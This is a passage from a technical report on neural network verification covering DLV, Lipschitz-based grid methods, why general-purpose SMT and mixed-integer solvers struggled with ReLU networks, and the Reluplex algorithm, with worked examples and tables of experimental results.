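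The 61.5% is a minimum for the images tested. For the other 38.5%, the linear program leaves the question open.

### What local robustness leaves out

Even an exact proof of local robustness covers only the box around one chosen input. A new photograph of a cat, or a 3 in someone else's handwriting, will almost never fall within 20 brightness levels of a test image at every pixel, so a proof about the test images guarantees nothing about it.

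Requiring robustness at every input would not solve this, because no useful classifier could meet the requirement. If one image is labeled 3 and another 8, gradually blending the first into the second must change the label somewhere, and at that point two almost identical images have different labels. The user therefore has to choose inputs well inside a class, and a distance small enough that the label should stay the same.

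The distance measure is also only a rough substitute for human judgement. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel barely changes its appearance but can turn black pixels white, which puts the shifted image far outside the box. Goodfellow and colleagues could justify changes as large as 0.25 on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all either ink or background, and people can still read the altered digits. Changes this large would be harder to justify for photographs.

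The case for local robustness is that people could state it precisely and check it with a solver, even for classifiers whose correct behaviour nobody can specify in general. If a verifier could calculate ρ exactly for a random sample of images, the adversarial frequency in that sample would also estimate how often the network is fragile on new images from the same source, though it would not prove anything about any one of them. Bastani and colleagues left properties other than robustness to future work.

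## DLV and layer-by-layer search (2016)

The linear program of Bastani and colleagues can miss an adversarial example near an image if the example lies in another linear region. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), at the University of Oxford, presented a method that always finds a misclassification in a given region if there is one. Their paper, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, also introduced a tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification). They posted the first version in October 2016 and published a revised one at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2017. DLV runs the network on a finite set of points around the image and uses the SMT solver Z3 to carry the search from one layer to the next, rather than translating the whole network into one formula.

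### Regions, manipulations and ladders

Huang and colleagues define safety for a single classification decision. The user chooses a region around an image x in which a person would give every image the same label. The network is safe at x if it gives every point in the region the same label as x. If the region is a box, this is local robustness. The definition also applies to a hidden layer, where a point is a list of neuron values and the remaining layers determine its label.

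A region contains infinitely many points, so DLV explores it in steps called manipulations. A manipulation can represent a scratch or a change of camera angle, but the ones DLV generates automatically just move some of the dimensions up or down by a fixed amount. Each of n dimensions can go down, stay or go up, and at least one must move, which gives 3ⁿ − 1 manipulations.

Take an image with two pixels, both of brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel may change by up to 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. There are eight manipulations, and applying them repeatedly produces chains such as

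(0.5, 0.5) → (0.6, 0.5) → (0.7, 0.6)

Huang and colleagues call such a chain a ladder. This ladder ends if the next step would raise the first pixel to 0.8, outside the region. Together, the ladders form a tree that starts at the original image and visits 5 × 5 = 25 different points. The search compares the network's labels at these points.

Each manipulation also stands for the rectangle between its two ends. The step from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6), for example, stands for the square in which both pixels lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Sixteen such squares cover the whole region. If no step on any ladder changes the label, the network is "safe with respect to the manipulations".

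### When a finite search is a proof

Suppose the network mislabels every image whose first pixel is between 0.53 and 0.57. The network labels all 25 points correctly, even though the region contains many adversarial examples. Halving the step size raises the number of points to 81 and reveals the error at 0.55, but the search could still miss a narrower strip.

Huang and colleagues introduce minimal manipulations to exclude such cases. A manipulation is minimal if no finer steps between its ends reach a point labelled differently from both ends. If both ends of a minimal manipulation have the same label, so does every point in the rectangle between them. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example is not minimal because it contains the strip.

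They prove that if the network is safe throughout the region, the search finds no change of label, whatever the step size. They also prove that if the search finds no change of label and all the manipulations are minimal, the network is safe throughout the region.

Huang and colleagues describe their method as sound, and as complete if the manipulations are minimal. Under the definitions used for the other verifiers in this report, minimality is a condition for soundness, because without it DLV can report that an unsafe network is safe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical and that checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network.

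### Into the deeper layers

To compensate for this, DLV repeats the search in deeper layers with finer steps. If it finds no misclassification in one layer, it moves to the next, and it stops when it finds one or reaches the output. Huang and colleagues chose this approach because researchers believe that deeper layers represent images in a way that makes classes easier to separate.

The new region, mapped back to the previous layer, must cover the region there, and a series of manipulations in the new layer must be able to reproduce each manipulation in the previous layer. Huang and colleagues prove that, under the second of these conditions, safety with respect to the manipulations in the new layer implies safety with respect to those in the previous layer.

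DLV uses Z3 mainly to find regions and step sizes that meet these conditions. The region formula requires the new region, when mapped back, to contain every point of the old one, and DLV enlarges the new region until it does. The manipulation formula requires that, for every point and every old manipulation, some series of at most h new steps leads to the same place. Both formulas contain "for all", whereas the earlier tools only searched for a single violating input.

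DLV also uses Z3 to help label points in hidden layers. It looks for an image that produces the point's neuron values, then runs the network on that image. It encodes piecewise linear layers as constraints for Z3 to solve backwards, and inverts sigmoids directly. If no image produces those values, DLV discards the point.

Reproducing the old manipulations exactly led to very small steps and too much computation. DLV therefore accepts an approximation in which the target only has to lie in the rectangle of one of the new steps, and the ends of that step must be no further apart than a set precision. This weakens the link between layers, since the theorem assumes exact reproduction.

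A small experiment shows the danger of large steps and the benefit of searching deeper layers. Huang and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs to decide whether a point lies above or below a curve. They chose the input (3.59, 1.11), let each coordinate vary by 1.0, and used a step size of 1.0. The curve runs through this region, but all nine points tested had the same label, so DLV found the network safe with respect to these manipulations. DLV then varied two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and found a change of label. A deeper search is not guaranteed to correct such mistakes in every case.

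### Searching a few neurons at a time

With one step in each direction, each neuron has three possible values, so 150 neurons give about 4 × 10⁷¹ points to search. DLV first limits the search to the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, because Huang and colleagues expect changing these is most likely to alter the label. It then divides the chosen neurons into groups, called features, and searches each group separately. In the image experiments each group had five neurons, so 150 neurons form 30 groups of 243 points each, or 7,290 points in total.

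This saving depends on assuming that the features are independent. If the label of the two-pixel image changed only when both pixels reached 0.7, varying each pixel separately around the original would miss the change. DLV works through the features in a single order or tries several orders, which covers some combinations but far from all. A "safe" result can therefore be wrong even if the steps are small enough.

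### The image experiments

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They started each run in a hidden layer and let each selected neuron change by −1, 0 or +1.

| Images | Network parameters | Most neurons varied | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 600,810 | 150 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,250,858 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
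| German traffic signs | not stated | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes in two examples |
| ImageNet photographs | 138,357,544 | 20,000 | not stated |

DLV explored only a small part of each network, so the parameter counts overstate how far it went beyond earlier verifiers. The first hidden layer of the MNIST network has 21,632 neurons, so 150 is about 0.7% of them. For most images, DLV found a change of label by altering fewer than 100 neurons. With a limit of 40 neurons, it could pass through every layer and report an image safe.

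After about 20 minutes, DLV found an altered version of a stop sign that the network labelled as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. It took only seconds to find an altered version of a speed limit 80 sign that the network also labelled as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.99.

The ImageNet network was VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. DLV began its search in the second layer, which has 3,211,264 neurons. It changed the label of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 of those neurons. For another street sign, it found no adversarial example with 20,000 neurons, about 0.6% of the layer, and reported the image safe for that setting.

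Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks, which search for adversarial examples but prove nothing if they find none. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which uses the network's derivatives to choose which pixels to change. The test used 500 MNIST images, and DLV followed a single order of features.

| Method | Setting | Images with an adversarial example found (%) | Average Euclidean distance | Average Manhattan distance |
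|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | change of 0.1 per pixel | 17.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.2 | 70.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.4 | 97.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 neurons | 52.3 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 neurons | 79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 neurons | 98 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | change of 0.1 per pixel | 92 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | 0.4 | 99 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

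(A Manhattan distance adds up the changes to all the pixels and cannot be smaller than the Euclidean distance, so these figures must be scaled in some way.)

At the settings with the highest success rates, JSMA found the closest adversarial examples and DLV the next closest. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it searched for all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues considered the two similar in speed. On one image of a 7, they let DLV manipulate pixels directly and try several orders of features. DLV then found a slightly closer adversarial example than JSMA had, at a Euclidean distance of 0.14 instead of 0.17.

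The table also shows that an image can have an adversarial example even when DLV finds none. With 150 neurons, DLV failed on 21% of the images, while JSMA at its higher setting failed on 1%. At least 20% of the images therefore had an adversarial example that DLV missed. Those examples may lie outside the regions DLV searched, so they need not contradict its results, but a user could easily assume that "safe" rules them out.

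### Are pixels discrete enough?

Katz and colleagues objected that an UNSAT result from this method is valid only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region, since there could be irregularities between the points. Reluplex avoids this problem by checking the continuous region directly.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues defend discretisation by arguing that digital images consist of discrete pixels, with 8 bits for each colour value. They add that the benefits of handling continuous regions are not yet clear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. They also doubt that Reluplex could scale from 300 ReLUs to the 630,016 they count in their MNIST network.

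The point about pixels holds for the input layer, because an 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values. A region therefore contains finitely many stored images, and checking them all would be a proof about those images. A verifier for continuous regions may also return an adversarial example that no stored image can reproduce, a problem Bastani and colleagues had encountered.

Such a proof must check every combination of pixel changes in steps of one brightness level, or 1/255 of the range. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can change by one level up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ images to check. Huang and colleagues call an exhaustive search in unit steps impractical. When DLV manipulated pixels directly, in the comparison with JSMA, it changed them by 1.0, the full range from black to white.

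The defence fails in hidden layers because they have no natural unit step. Suppose a neuron computes 0.3p + 0.5q from two pixels p and q, measured in brightness levels. If each pixel changes by at most one level, the neuron's value can change by 0, ±0.2, ±0.3, ±0.5 or ±0.8. A search with a step size of 1 tries changes of −1, 0 and +1. It misses all eight non-zero changes that real images can cause, and no real image can cause the two non-zero changes it tries.

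DLV's rules for refining manipulations could help if the search began with unit steps at the pixels, but the image experiments began in a hidden layer, so there were no pixel steps to refine. The appeal to linearity does not help either, because although it may explain why adversarial examples exist, it does not limit what a network does between two particular points.

This objection does not affect the adversarial examples, because anyone can check them by running the network. The "safe" results, however, are evidence only about the points that DLV tried. Urban and Miné nevertheless list DLV among the methods they describe as both sound and complete. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), co-written by two of DLV's authors, classifies it more cautiously. It lists Reluplex and Planet under deterministic guarantees but puts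 DLV with methods that compute converging bounds.

### Lipschitz constants and the step size

The Oxford researchers and their collaborators next looked for a step size they could justify mathematically. Like Zakrzewski in 2001, they used Lipschitz constants, which bound how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes.

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) made the first attempt in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that checking a grid of images is enough if the step size τ is at most 2ℓ/K, where K is a Lipschitz constant for the network's confidence in a label and ℓ is the smallest difference in that confidence between any two images with different labels. Two images just on either side of a class boundary can have almost the same confidence, so over a continuous set of images ℓ is zero and no positive step size satisfies the condition.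 They suggested estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which gives a positive value but does not prove that checking the grid is enough.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, removed this problem by using the margin at each grid point. Suppose the network labels a grid point A, and its confidence in A exceeds its confidence in any other label by at least g. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, every image in the region is within τ/2 of some grid point. Over that distance the confidence in A can fall by at most K_A·τ/2, and the confidence in another label B can rise by at most K_B·τ/2. The label cannot change if

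τ ≤ 2g / (K_A + K_B)

for every other label B. If this is true at all the grid points, checking them settles whether the region is safe. It also locates the nearest adversarial example to within τ/2. If the nearest one on a grid with step size 0.1 is at distance 0.2, the true minimum is between 0.15 and 0.2.

The step size of 0.1 in the two-pixel example violates this condition. The mislabelled strip begins 0.03 away from the grid points at 0.5, so the margin must fall from g at those points to zero within a distance of 0.03. K_A + K_B must therefore be at least g/0.03, which means τ can be at most 0.06.

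The condition is difficult to use on real networks because, as Wu and colleagues note, a tight Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate. They therefore assume that some constant exists and choose a step size in advance, so the guarantee depends on whether that choice meets the condition. The search tree also remains enormous, at roughly 1000²⁰ by their estimate, even for small images such as those in MNIST. Their tool, DeepGame, therefore computes upper and lower bounds on the distance that improve as it runs.

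*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) dropped the fixed grid. Its tool, DeepGO, finds the smallest and largest values of an output over a region. DeepGO bounds the output between neighbouring inputs, as Zakrzewski did, but chooses the inputs as it goes. To find the minimum, it picks each new input where the lower bound is lowest, so it runs the network few times in parts of the region that cannot contain the minimum. It stops when this bound is close enough to the lowest output found so far.

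DeepGO only needs to run the network, so it can handle networks with millions of neurons. When several inputs vary, however, it nests the search over one input inside the search over another. If each search tries 20 values, three inputs take 8,000 runs and ten take about 10¹³.

To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues also estimate the Lipschitz constant K by taking the steepest slope between the inputs tried so far and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. They argue that the search still converges in the limit, but a search that stops after finitely many runs may have used too small a K. On the toy network with a spike between 501 and 503, all 101 test outputs are zero, so an estimate of K from those points would also be zero and the search would stop without finding the spike.

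## Why general-purpose solvers failed on ReLU networks

DLV and its successors ran a network on chosen points and then had to justify their conclusions about the inputs in between. A solver that receives the whole network as constraints leaves no inputs unchecked. SMT and mixed-integer solvers could already handle the constraints that describe a ReLU network, which are linear constraints joined by "or". In practice, they struggled with networks of a few hundred ReLUs, far smaller than an image classifier.

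### Eight queries on two networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested existing solvers as a baseline for their own verifier, Reluplex. They used four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT) and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They arbitrarily chose two networks from the aircraft system ACAS Xu, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, and wrote eight queries. Each query tested only whether a certain output could reach a certain constant, and all eight were satisfiable. The table gives the solving times in seconds, with a dash where a solver found no answer within four hours.

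| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSAT | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Reluplex took 137 seconds for all eight queries combined. The gap is too large to be random variation in run time, but eight queries on two networks are a small sample, and Reluplex's developers chose them.

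The trial also did not compare the solvers on proving a property. A solver can stop at the first suitable input when a query is satisfiable, but it must rule out every case to answer UNSAT. A tool can do well at one task and badly at the other. Bunel, Lu and colleagues therefore reported the two kinds of query separately in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2020), and found that Planet solved none of the satisfiable queries in their ACAS Xu collection.

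Ehlers got a similar result on a smaller network that predicts collisions between vehicles. He tried Yices and Gurobi on 500 queries and found both too slow for practical verification when he gave them only the plain encoding. Z3 again did much worse than Yices.

Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, but did not test either explanation separately. "No direct support" also covers several different problems, which a very small network can help to separate.

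### Two ways to write a ReLU

The network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and an output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

The output y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, and the query "can y reach 1.5?" is UNSAT. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this. It bounds a and b separately, each between 0 and 1, and so gives y an upper bound of 2, even though a and b are never both positive.

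For the SMT solvers, Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else expression: if the input is at least 0, the output equals the input, and otherwise it is 0. For the example, this amounts to two disjunctions:

(x < 0 and a = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and a = x)

(x > 0 and b = 0) or (x ≤ 0 and b = −x)

The Boolean engine chooses one side of each, which gives four cases:

| a | b | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
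| active | active | x = 0, so y = 0 |
| active | inactive | y = x, so y is at most 1 |
| inactive | active | y = −x, so y is at most 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x is both below and above 0, which is impossible |

No case allows y to reach 1.5, so the solver answers UNSAT.

Gurobi does not accept "or" between linear constraints in this form, so Katz and colleagues used a big-M encoding. It gives each ReLU a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and uses a large constant M to turn constraints on and off. (They used a pair of switches that add up to 1, which is equivalent.) For a ReLU with input z and output a, the constraints are:

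a ≥ 0

z − M(1 − δ) ≤ a ≤ z + M(1 − δ)

a ≤ Mδ

z ≤ Mδ

If δ = 1, the second line becomes z ≤ a ≤ z, so the output a equals the input z and the ReLU is active. The last two lines then only require a and z to be at most M. If δ = 0, the last two lines force a to be 0 and z to be 0 or less, and the second line only requires z to be between −M and M.

M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value that z can take. With M = 0.5 in the example, the constraints would exclude every x below -0.5 or above 0.5. A solver asked whether y can reach 0.8 would wrongly answer UNSAT, although x = 0.8 is a solution. Katz and colleagues chose a very large M to avoid this mistake.

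### Up to 2ⁿ cases

With either encoding, a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. A computer that checked a billion cases per second would take about 2.4 hours to check all 2⁴³ cases for 43 ReLUs. Each additional ReLU would double that time, and the aircraft networks have 300.

The difficulty is not specific to these encodings. To prove that verification is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues showed how to build any Boolean puzzle of a standard form into a ReLU network. Take the clause "p or q or not r", with each variable equal to 0 or 1. The network computes

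c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If the clause is true, the inner sum is at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and c = 1. If the clause is false, the inner sum and c are both 0. The network sums c over all the clauses, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A solver that could always answer such queries quickly could also solve every Boolean puzzle quickly.

The proof also has to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. A shifted copy of the absolute-value network does this: ReLU(p − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − p) is the distance from p to 0.5, and for p between 0 and 1 it reaches 0.5 only at the two ends. (Katz and colleagues use a similar pair of ReLUs, but every p between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition they print, so it needs a correction like this one.)

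This result concerns the worst case and does not show that the aircraft networks are hard to verify. Reluplex solved each of the eight queries in the trial in at most 93 seconds, so they required far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ steps.

Most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases cannot occur. The 50 ReLUs in the first layer switch phase along 50 flat boundaries, which divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer can divide each piece into at most that many smaller pieces. Six layers therefore allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. That is still far too many pieces to check one by one, but nearly all the combinations are contradictory, so a solver's speed depends on how early it detects the contradictions.

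Katz and colleagues write that the worst-case behaviour also appears in practice, as other researchers had observed. For the SMT solvers in the trial, they report only running times, not how many cases each one tried. They had better evidence for Gurobi, whose logs showed that it answered quickly whenever it did not need to split cases and ran out of time whenever it did. The logs did not show why splitting took so long.

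### Little learned from each failure

An SMT solver's Boolean engine assigns the phases of a and b independently, so it may set both ReLUs to inactive until the arithmetic solver rejects the combination. In a deep network, the phases in one layer can determine many phases in the next, and the engine also has to find these dependencies through rejected combinations.

Solvers are supposed to make up for this lack of information by learning a clause from each failure, a technique Albarghouthi calls a key idea in modern SAT and SMT solvers. Shorter clauses help more, because a clause that names k phases excludes one in 2ᵏ of all phase combinations. A clause with five phases excludes about 3% of combinations, and one with 50 excludes less than one in 10¹⁵.

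The problem is worse with ten copies of the absolute-value network, each with its own input. Suppose the query is whether their outputs can add up to 15. The true maximum is 10, so the answer is UNSAT. There are 20 ReLUs and 1,048,576 combinations of phases. When the solver tries setting both ReLUs in one copy to inactive, it learns a clause with only two phases, which removes a quarter of all combinations. Ten such clauses, one for each copy, still leave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

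Each of these combinations fails only because the total is too small. The disjunctions put no upper limit on a ReLU's output until the engine has chosen its phase, so the arithmetic solver needs the phases of all 20 ReLUs to prove this. Each new clause therefore contains 20 phases and rules out only one combination. A solver that relies on these disjunctions alone has to refute all 59,049 separately. With 150 copies, which also have 300 ReLUs, the number is about 4 × 10⁷¹.

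Later verifiers provide indirect evidence that real queries allow shorter clauses. In Planet, Ehlers used a slower method of tracing each contradiction to the phases responsible, and observed that it produced much shorter clauses. He thought the faster method that Yices uses was less suitable for these queries, although he based this only on how Yices performed. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) works through an example in which a learned clause links the phases of two neurons, so that once the solver has set one, it can infer the other without guessing.

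*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added clause learning to the verifier Marabou. In one query about a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, Marabou explored 179 states before proving the property, while DeepCDCL explored 17. Across all the digit-recognition queries, however, DeepCDCL solved four more unsatisfiable queries than Marabou but six fewer satisfiable ones. When DeepCDCL entered a part of the search space with no solution, it stayed there until it had proved that none existed, while Marabou used parallel threads to search more widely.

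All eight queries in the 2017 trial were satisfiable, so the SMT solvers might have failed there even with better clause learning. It is plausible that they learned too little, and the ten copies show how this can happen, but nobody measured the clauses that CVC4, Z3, Yices or MathSAT learned from the aircraft networks.

How a solver divides work between its Boolean and arithmetic parts may also matter. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write that a general-purpose SMT solver represents all the arithmetic constraints with Boolean variables. Their verifier, PICID, uses Boolean variables only for the phases of the neurons and leaves the other constraints to the arithmetic solver. When it proves a case impossible, it derives a clause from the proof, keeping only the phases that the proof needs. PICID significantly outperformed an existing SMT solver that produces proofs in the same format,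 so the gap between specialised and general-purpose tools persisted. The comparison does not separate the effect of the clauses from the effects of PICID's other features.

### Missing and loose bounds

A big-M encoding limits the output of an undecided ReLU, but the limit is useful only if M is small. In the relaxation that starts branch and bound, δ can be a fraction. For the ReLU with output a in the example, two of the constraints are

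a ≤ x + M(1 − δ) and a ≤ Mδ

Adding them cancels δ and gives a ≤ (x + M)/2. The same calculation for the other ReLU gives b ≤ (−x + M)/2. Adding these two results cancels x:

y = a + b ≤ M

So, for any valid M, the relaxation allows y to rise as high as M, whatever the network really does.

With M = 10, the solver's first linear program has a solution at x = 0 with a = b = 5 and y = 10. This is above 1.5, so the solver has to split. Suppose it splits on a first. Whether a is active (a = x) or inactive (a = 0), b is still undecided and y can reach 5.5. The solver must therefore split on b in both branches, which produces the same four cases as the disjunctions. In each case y is at most 1, so the solver returns UNSAT after seven linear programs.

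With M = 1, the first linear program already shows that y is at most 1, so the solver returns UNSAT without splitting. It would do the same for any M with 1 ≤ M < 1.5.

Both runs use the same network and query, and both encodings are exact once every switch is 0 or 1. The encodings differ only in how much their relaxations can rule out before the switches are fixed. In the larger network with ten copies, M = 1 limits each copy to 1 and the total to 10, so one linear program replaces the 59,049 separate refutations. The disjunctive encoding does not limit an undecided ReLU at all, so it is like a big-M encoding with an infinite M.

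The value M = 1 is easy to find here because x lies between −1 and 1, and a good mixed-integer solver might reduce M by itself. A small valid M is harder to find in deeper networks. Interval arithmetic can calculate a valid M for every neuron by passing ranges from layer to layer, but the ranges tend to widen. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 5, a range can become five times as wide at each layer, or 15,625 times as wide after six layers.

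Loose bounds also make it harder to find a solution to a satisfiable query, such as those in the trial. The relaxation appears to allow solutions in branches that have none, and the solver cannot discard those branches until it has split many more ReLUs. This fits what Katz and colleagues saw in Gurobi's logs.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They ran Gurobi on a big-M encoding of 188 queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours per query. Gurobi was much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with tighter bounds calculated by linear programs. It also performed worse when the separate constants for each neuron's lower and upper limits were replaced with a single M equal to the larger of the two. The solver and the kind of encoding stayed the same, so these comparisons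 isolate the effect of the bounds.

Ehlers likewise found that adding linear constraints on the ReLUs made both kinds of solver, Yices and Gurobi, much faster. Missing or loose bounds are therefore the possible cause with the strongest experimental support. Much of Gurobi's difficulty came from the encoding, so Katz and colleagues overgeneralized, at least for Gurobi, when they concluded from experiments that verification was beyond the reach of general-purpose tools.

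A very large M causes wrong answers too. Mixed-integer solvers that use floating-point arithmetic accept a switch as 0 if it is within a small tolerance of 0. Suppose M is 1,000,000 and the tolerance is 0.000001. At x = 0, the solver can set both switches to 0.00000075 and treat both ReLUs as inactive. But the constraint a ≤ Mδ then allows a = 0.75, and b can also be 0.75. The solver reports that y reaches 1.5, although the real output at x = 0 is 0.

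Bunel and colleagues had this problem on Ehlers's 500 collision queries. When they used Gurobi to search for any input that broke the rule, it sometimes returned an input that satisfied it, which they blamed on the large constants. They got correct answers to all 500 queries when they had Gurobi minimise the output instead and stop only when the output was strictly negative.

### Exact arithmetic

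The SMT solvers avoid these rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions, which takes longer because multiplication can add digits that the solver must store and process. For example, 0.137 times 0.291 is 0.039867, so two numbers with three decimal places produce one with six. Multiplying that by another number with three decimal places gives nine. According to Katz and colleagues, a large network can require millions of simplex steps, each with many multiplications and divisions, and exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower.

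A tenfold slowdown would not explain the results in the table. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and even if it had run ten times slower, its longest run would have taken about 16 minutes, well within the four-hour limit. But the slowdown could be much greater on the dense constraints of fully connected layers.

The other solvers' results also suggest that arithmetic was not the main problem. Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic and still failed on five of the eight queries. Yices and MathSAT both use exact arithmetic, yet Yices was about 2,000 times faster on one query and 260 times faster on another, so other differences between solvers can change the running time by far more than a factor of ten.

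Exact arithmetic must have slowed the SMT solvers somewhat, and Ehlers acknowledged that it put Yices at a disadvantage in his comparison. Neither he nor Katz and colleagues ran the same solver on the same queries with both exact and floating-point arithmetic, which would be necessary to measure the slowdown.

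## Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks (2017)

An SMT solver that treats each ReLU as an "or" has to choose whether the neuron is active or inactive before its arithmetic solver can use the constraint. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues developed at Stanford University, postpones this choice and often avoids it. It extends the simplex method by letting a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, then corrects these mismatches one by one, much as simplex corrects variables outside their bounds.

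### Pairs that may disagree

Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, z for its input and h for its output. Linear equations connect z to the previous layer and h to the next one. The condition h = max(0, z) is kept in a separate list, and the simplex rules do not enforce it.

Simplex stores the linear equations in a table called the tableau. Each row expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of the non-basic variables. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, and the basic variables then change with it. To change a basic variable, the solver first pivots, rearranging its row so that it swaps roles with a non-basic one. Pivoting rewrites the equations without changing their solutions. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its row can change in a direction that would bring it closer to its bounds, the linear constraints have no solution.

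Reluplex keeps these rules and adds four ways to deal with a pair in which h differs from max(0, z):

- set z equal to h, if z is non-basic and h is not negative;
- set h equal to max(0, z), if h is non-basic;
- pivot z or h, so that one of these repairs becomes possible;
- split the query into two cases, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0.

The solver repairs bounds first, and repairs ReLU pairs only when every variable is within its bounds. It returns SAT when all the pairs also satisfy the ReLU function, and UNSAT when every case has failed.

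### The paper's example

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

z₁ = x, z₂ = −x, y = h₁ + h₂

The weights in Katz and colleagues' figure and their equations both describe the absolute-value network used earlier to compare encodings, so y = |x|. They write that the output is always identical to the input, but at x = −1 the output is 1. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1, so the mistake does not affect the example.

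For each equation, Reluplex introduces an extra variable that must equal 0:

s₁ = z₁ − x, s₂ = z₂ + x, s₃ = y − h₁ − h₂

These three variables are basic at the start, and all variables have the value 0. The solver then takes five steps:

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
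| 2. Pivot s₃ with h₁, reset s₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Set z₁ equal to h₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot s₁ with x, reset s₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot s₂ with z₂, reset s₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2, every variable is within its bounds, but the first ReLU has input 0 and output 0.5. Step 3 corrects this mismatch but puts s₁ out of bounds. Step 4 corrects s₁ by moving x, which puts s₂ out of bounds, and step 5 corrects s₂. Both ReLU constraints now hold, so the solver returns x = 0.5 without splitting on either ReLU.

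### When repairs go in circles

If the solver had pivoted s₃ with h₂ in step 2, it would have tried to produce the output from the second ReLU. This is impossible here because x cannot go below 0, so z₂ = −x cannot be positive. Each time the solver raised z₂ to match h₂, the simplex rules would have pushed z₂ back to 0.

Reluplex therefore counts the repairs and ReLU pivots for each pair and splits on the pair when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. They expected this rule to limit splitting mostly to the problematic ReLUs.

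The limit also guarantees that the search ends. Simplex has known strategies that always finish, and a ReLU that the solver has split on stays in one phase for the rest of that branch. In the worst case, the solver splits on every ReLU, which leaves an ordinary linear program in each branch. Katz and colleagues prove that the rules are sound and complete. The main step in the soundness proof is to show that no rule can remove a real solution from every branch.

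Bunel and colleagues later described Reluplex as a form of branch and bound. Until Reluplex fixes the phase of a ReLU with input z and output h, its linear constraints require only that h is at least 0, at least z and at most the upper bound of z. If z lies between −1 and 1, h may be 1 even when z is 0. The solver can rule out few cases with constraints this loose, so its performance depends heavily on how tight the bounds are.

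### Tightening bounds and undoing splits

Reluplex derives new bounds from the rows of the tableau. If a row expresses a variable v as a sum of terms cⱼxⱼ, then

upper bound of v = Σ (cⱼ × upper bound of xⱼ) over positive cⱼ + Σ (cⱼ × lower bound of xⱼ) over negative cⱼ

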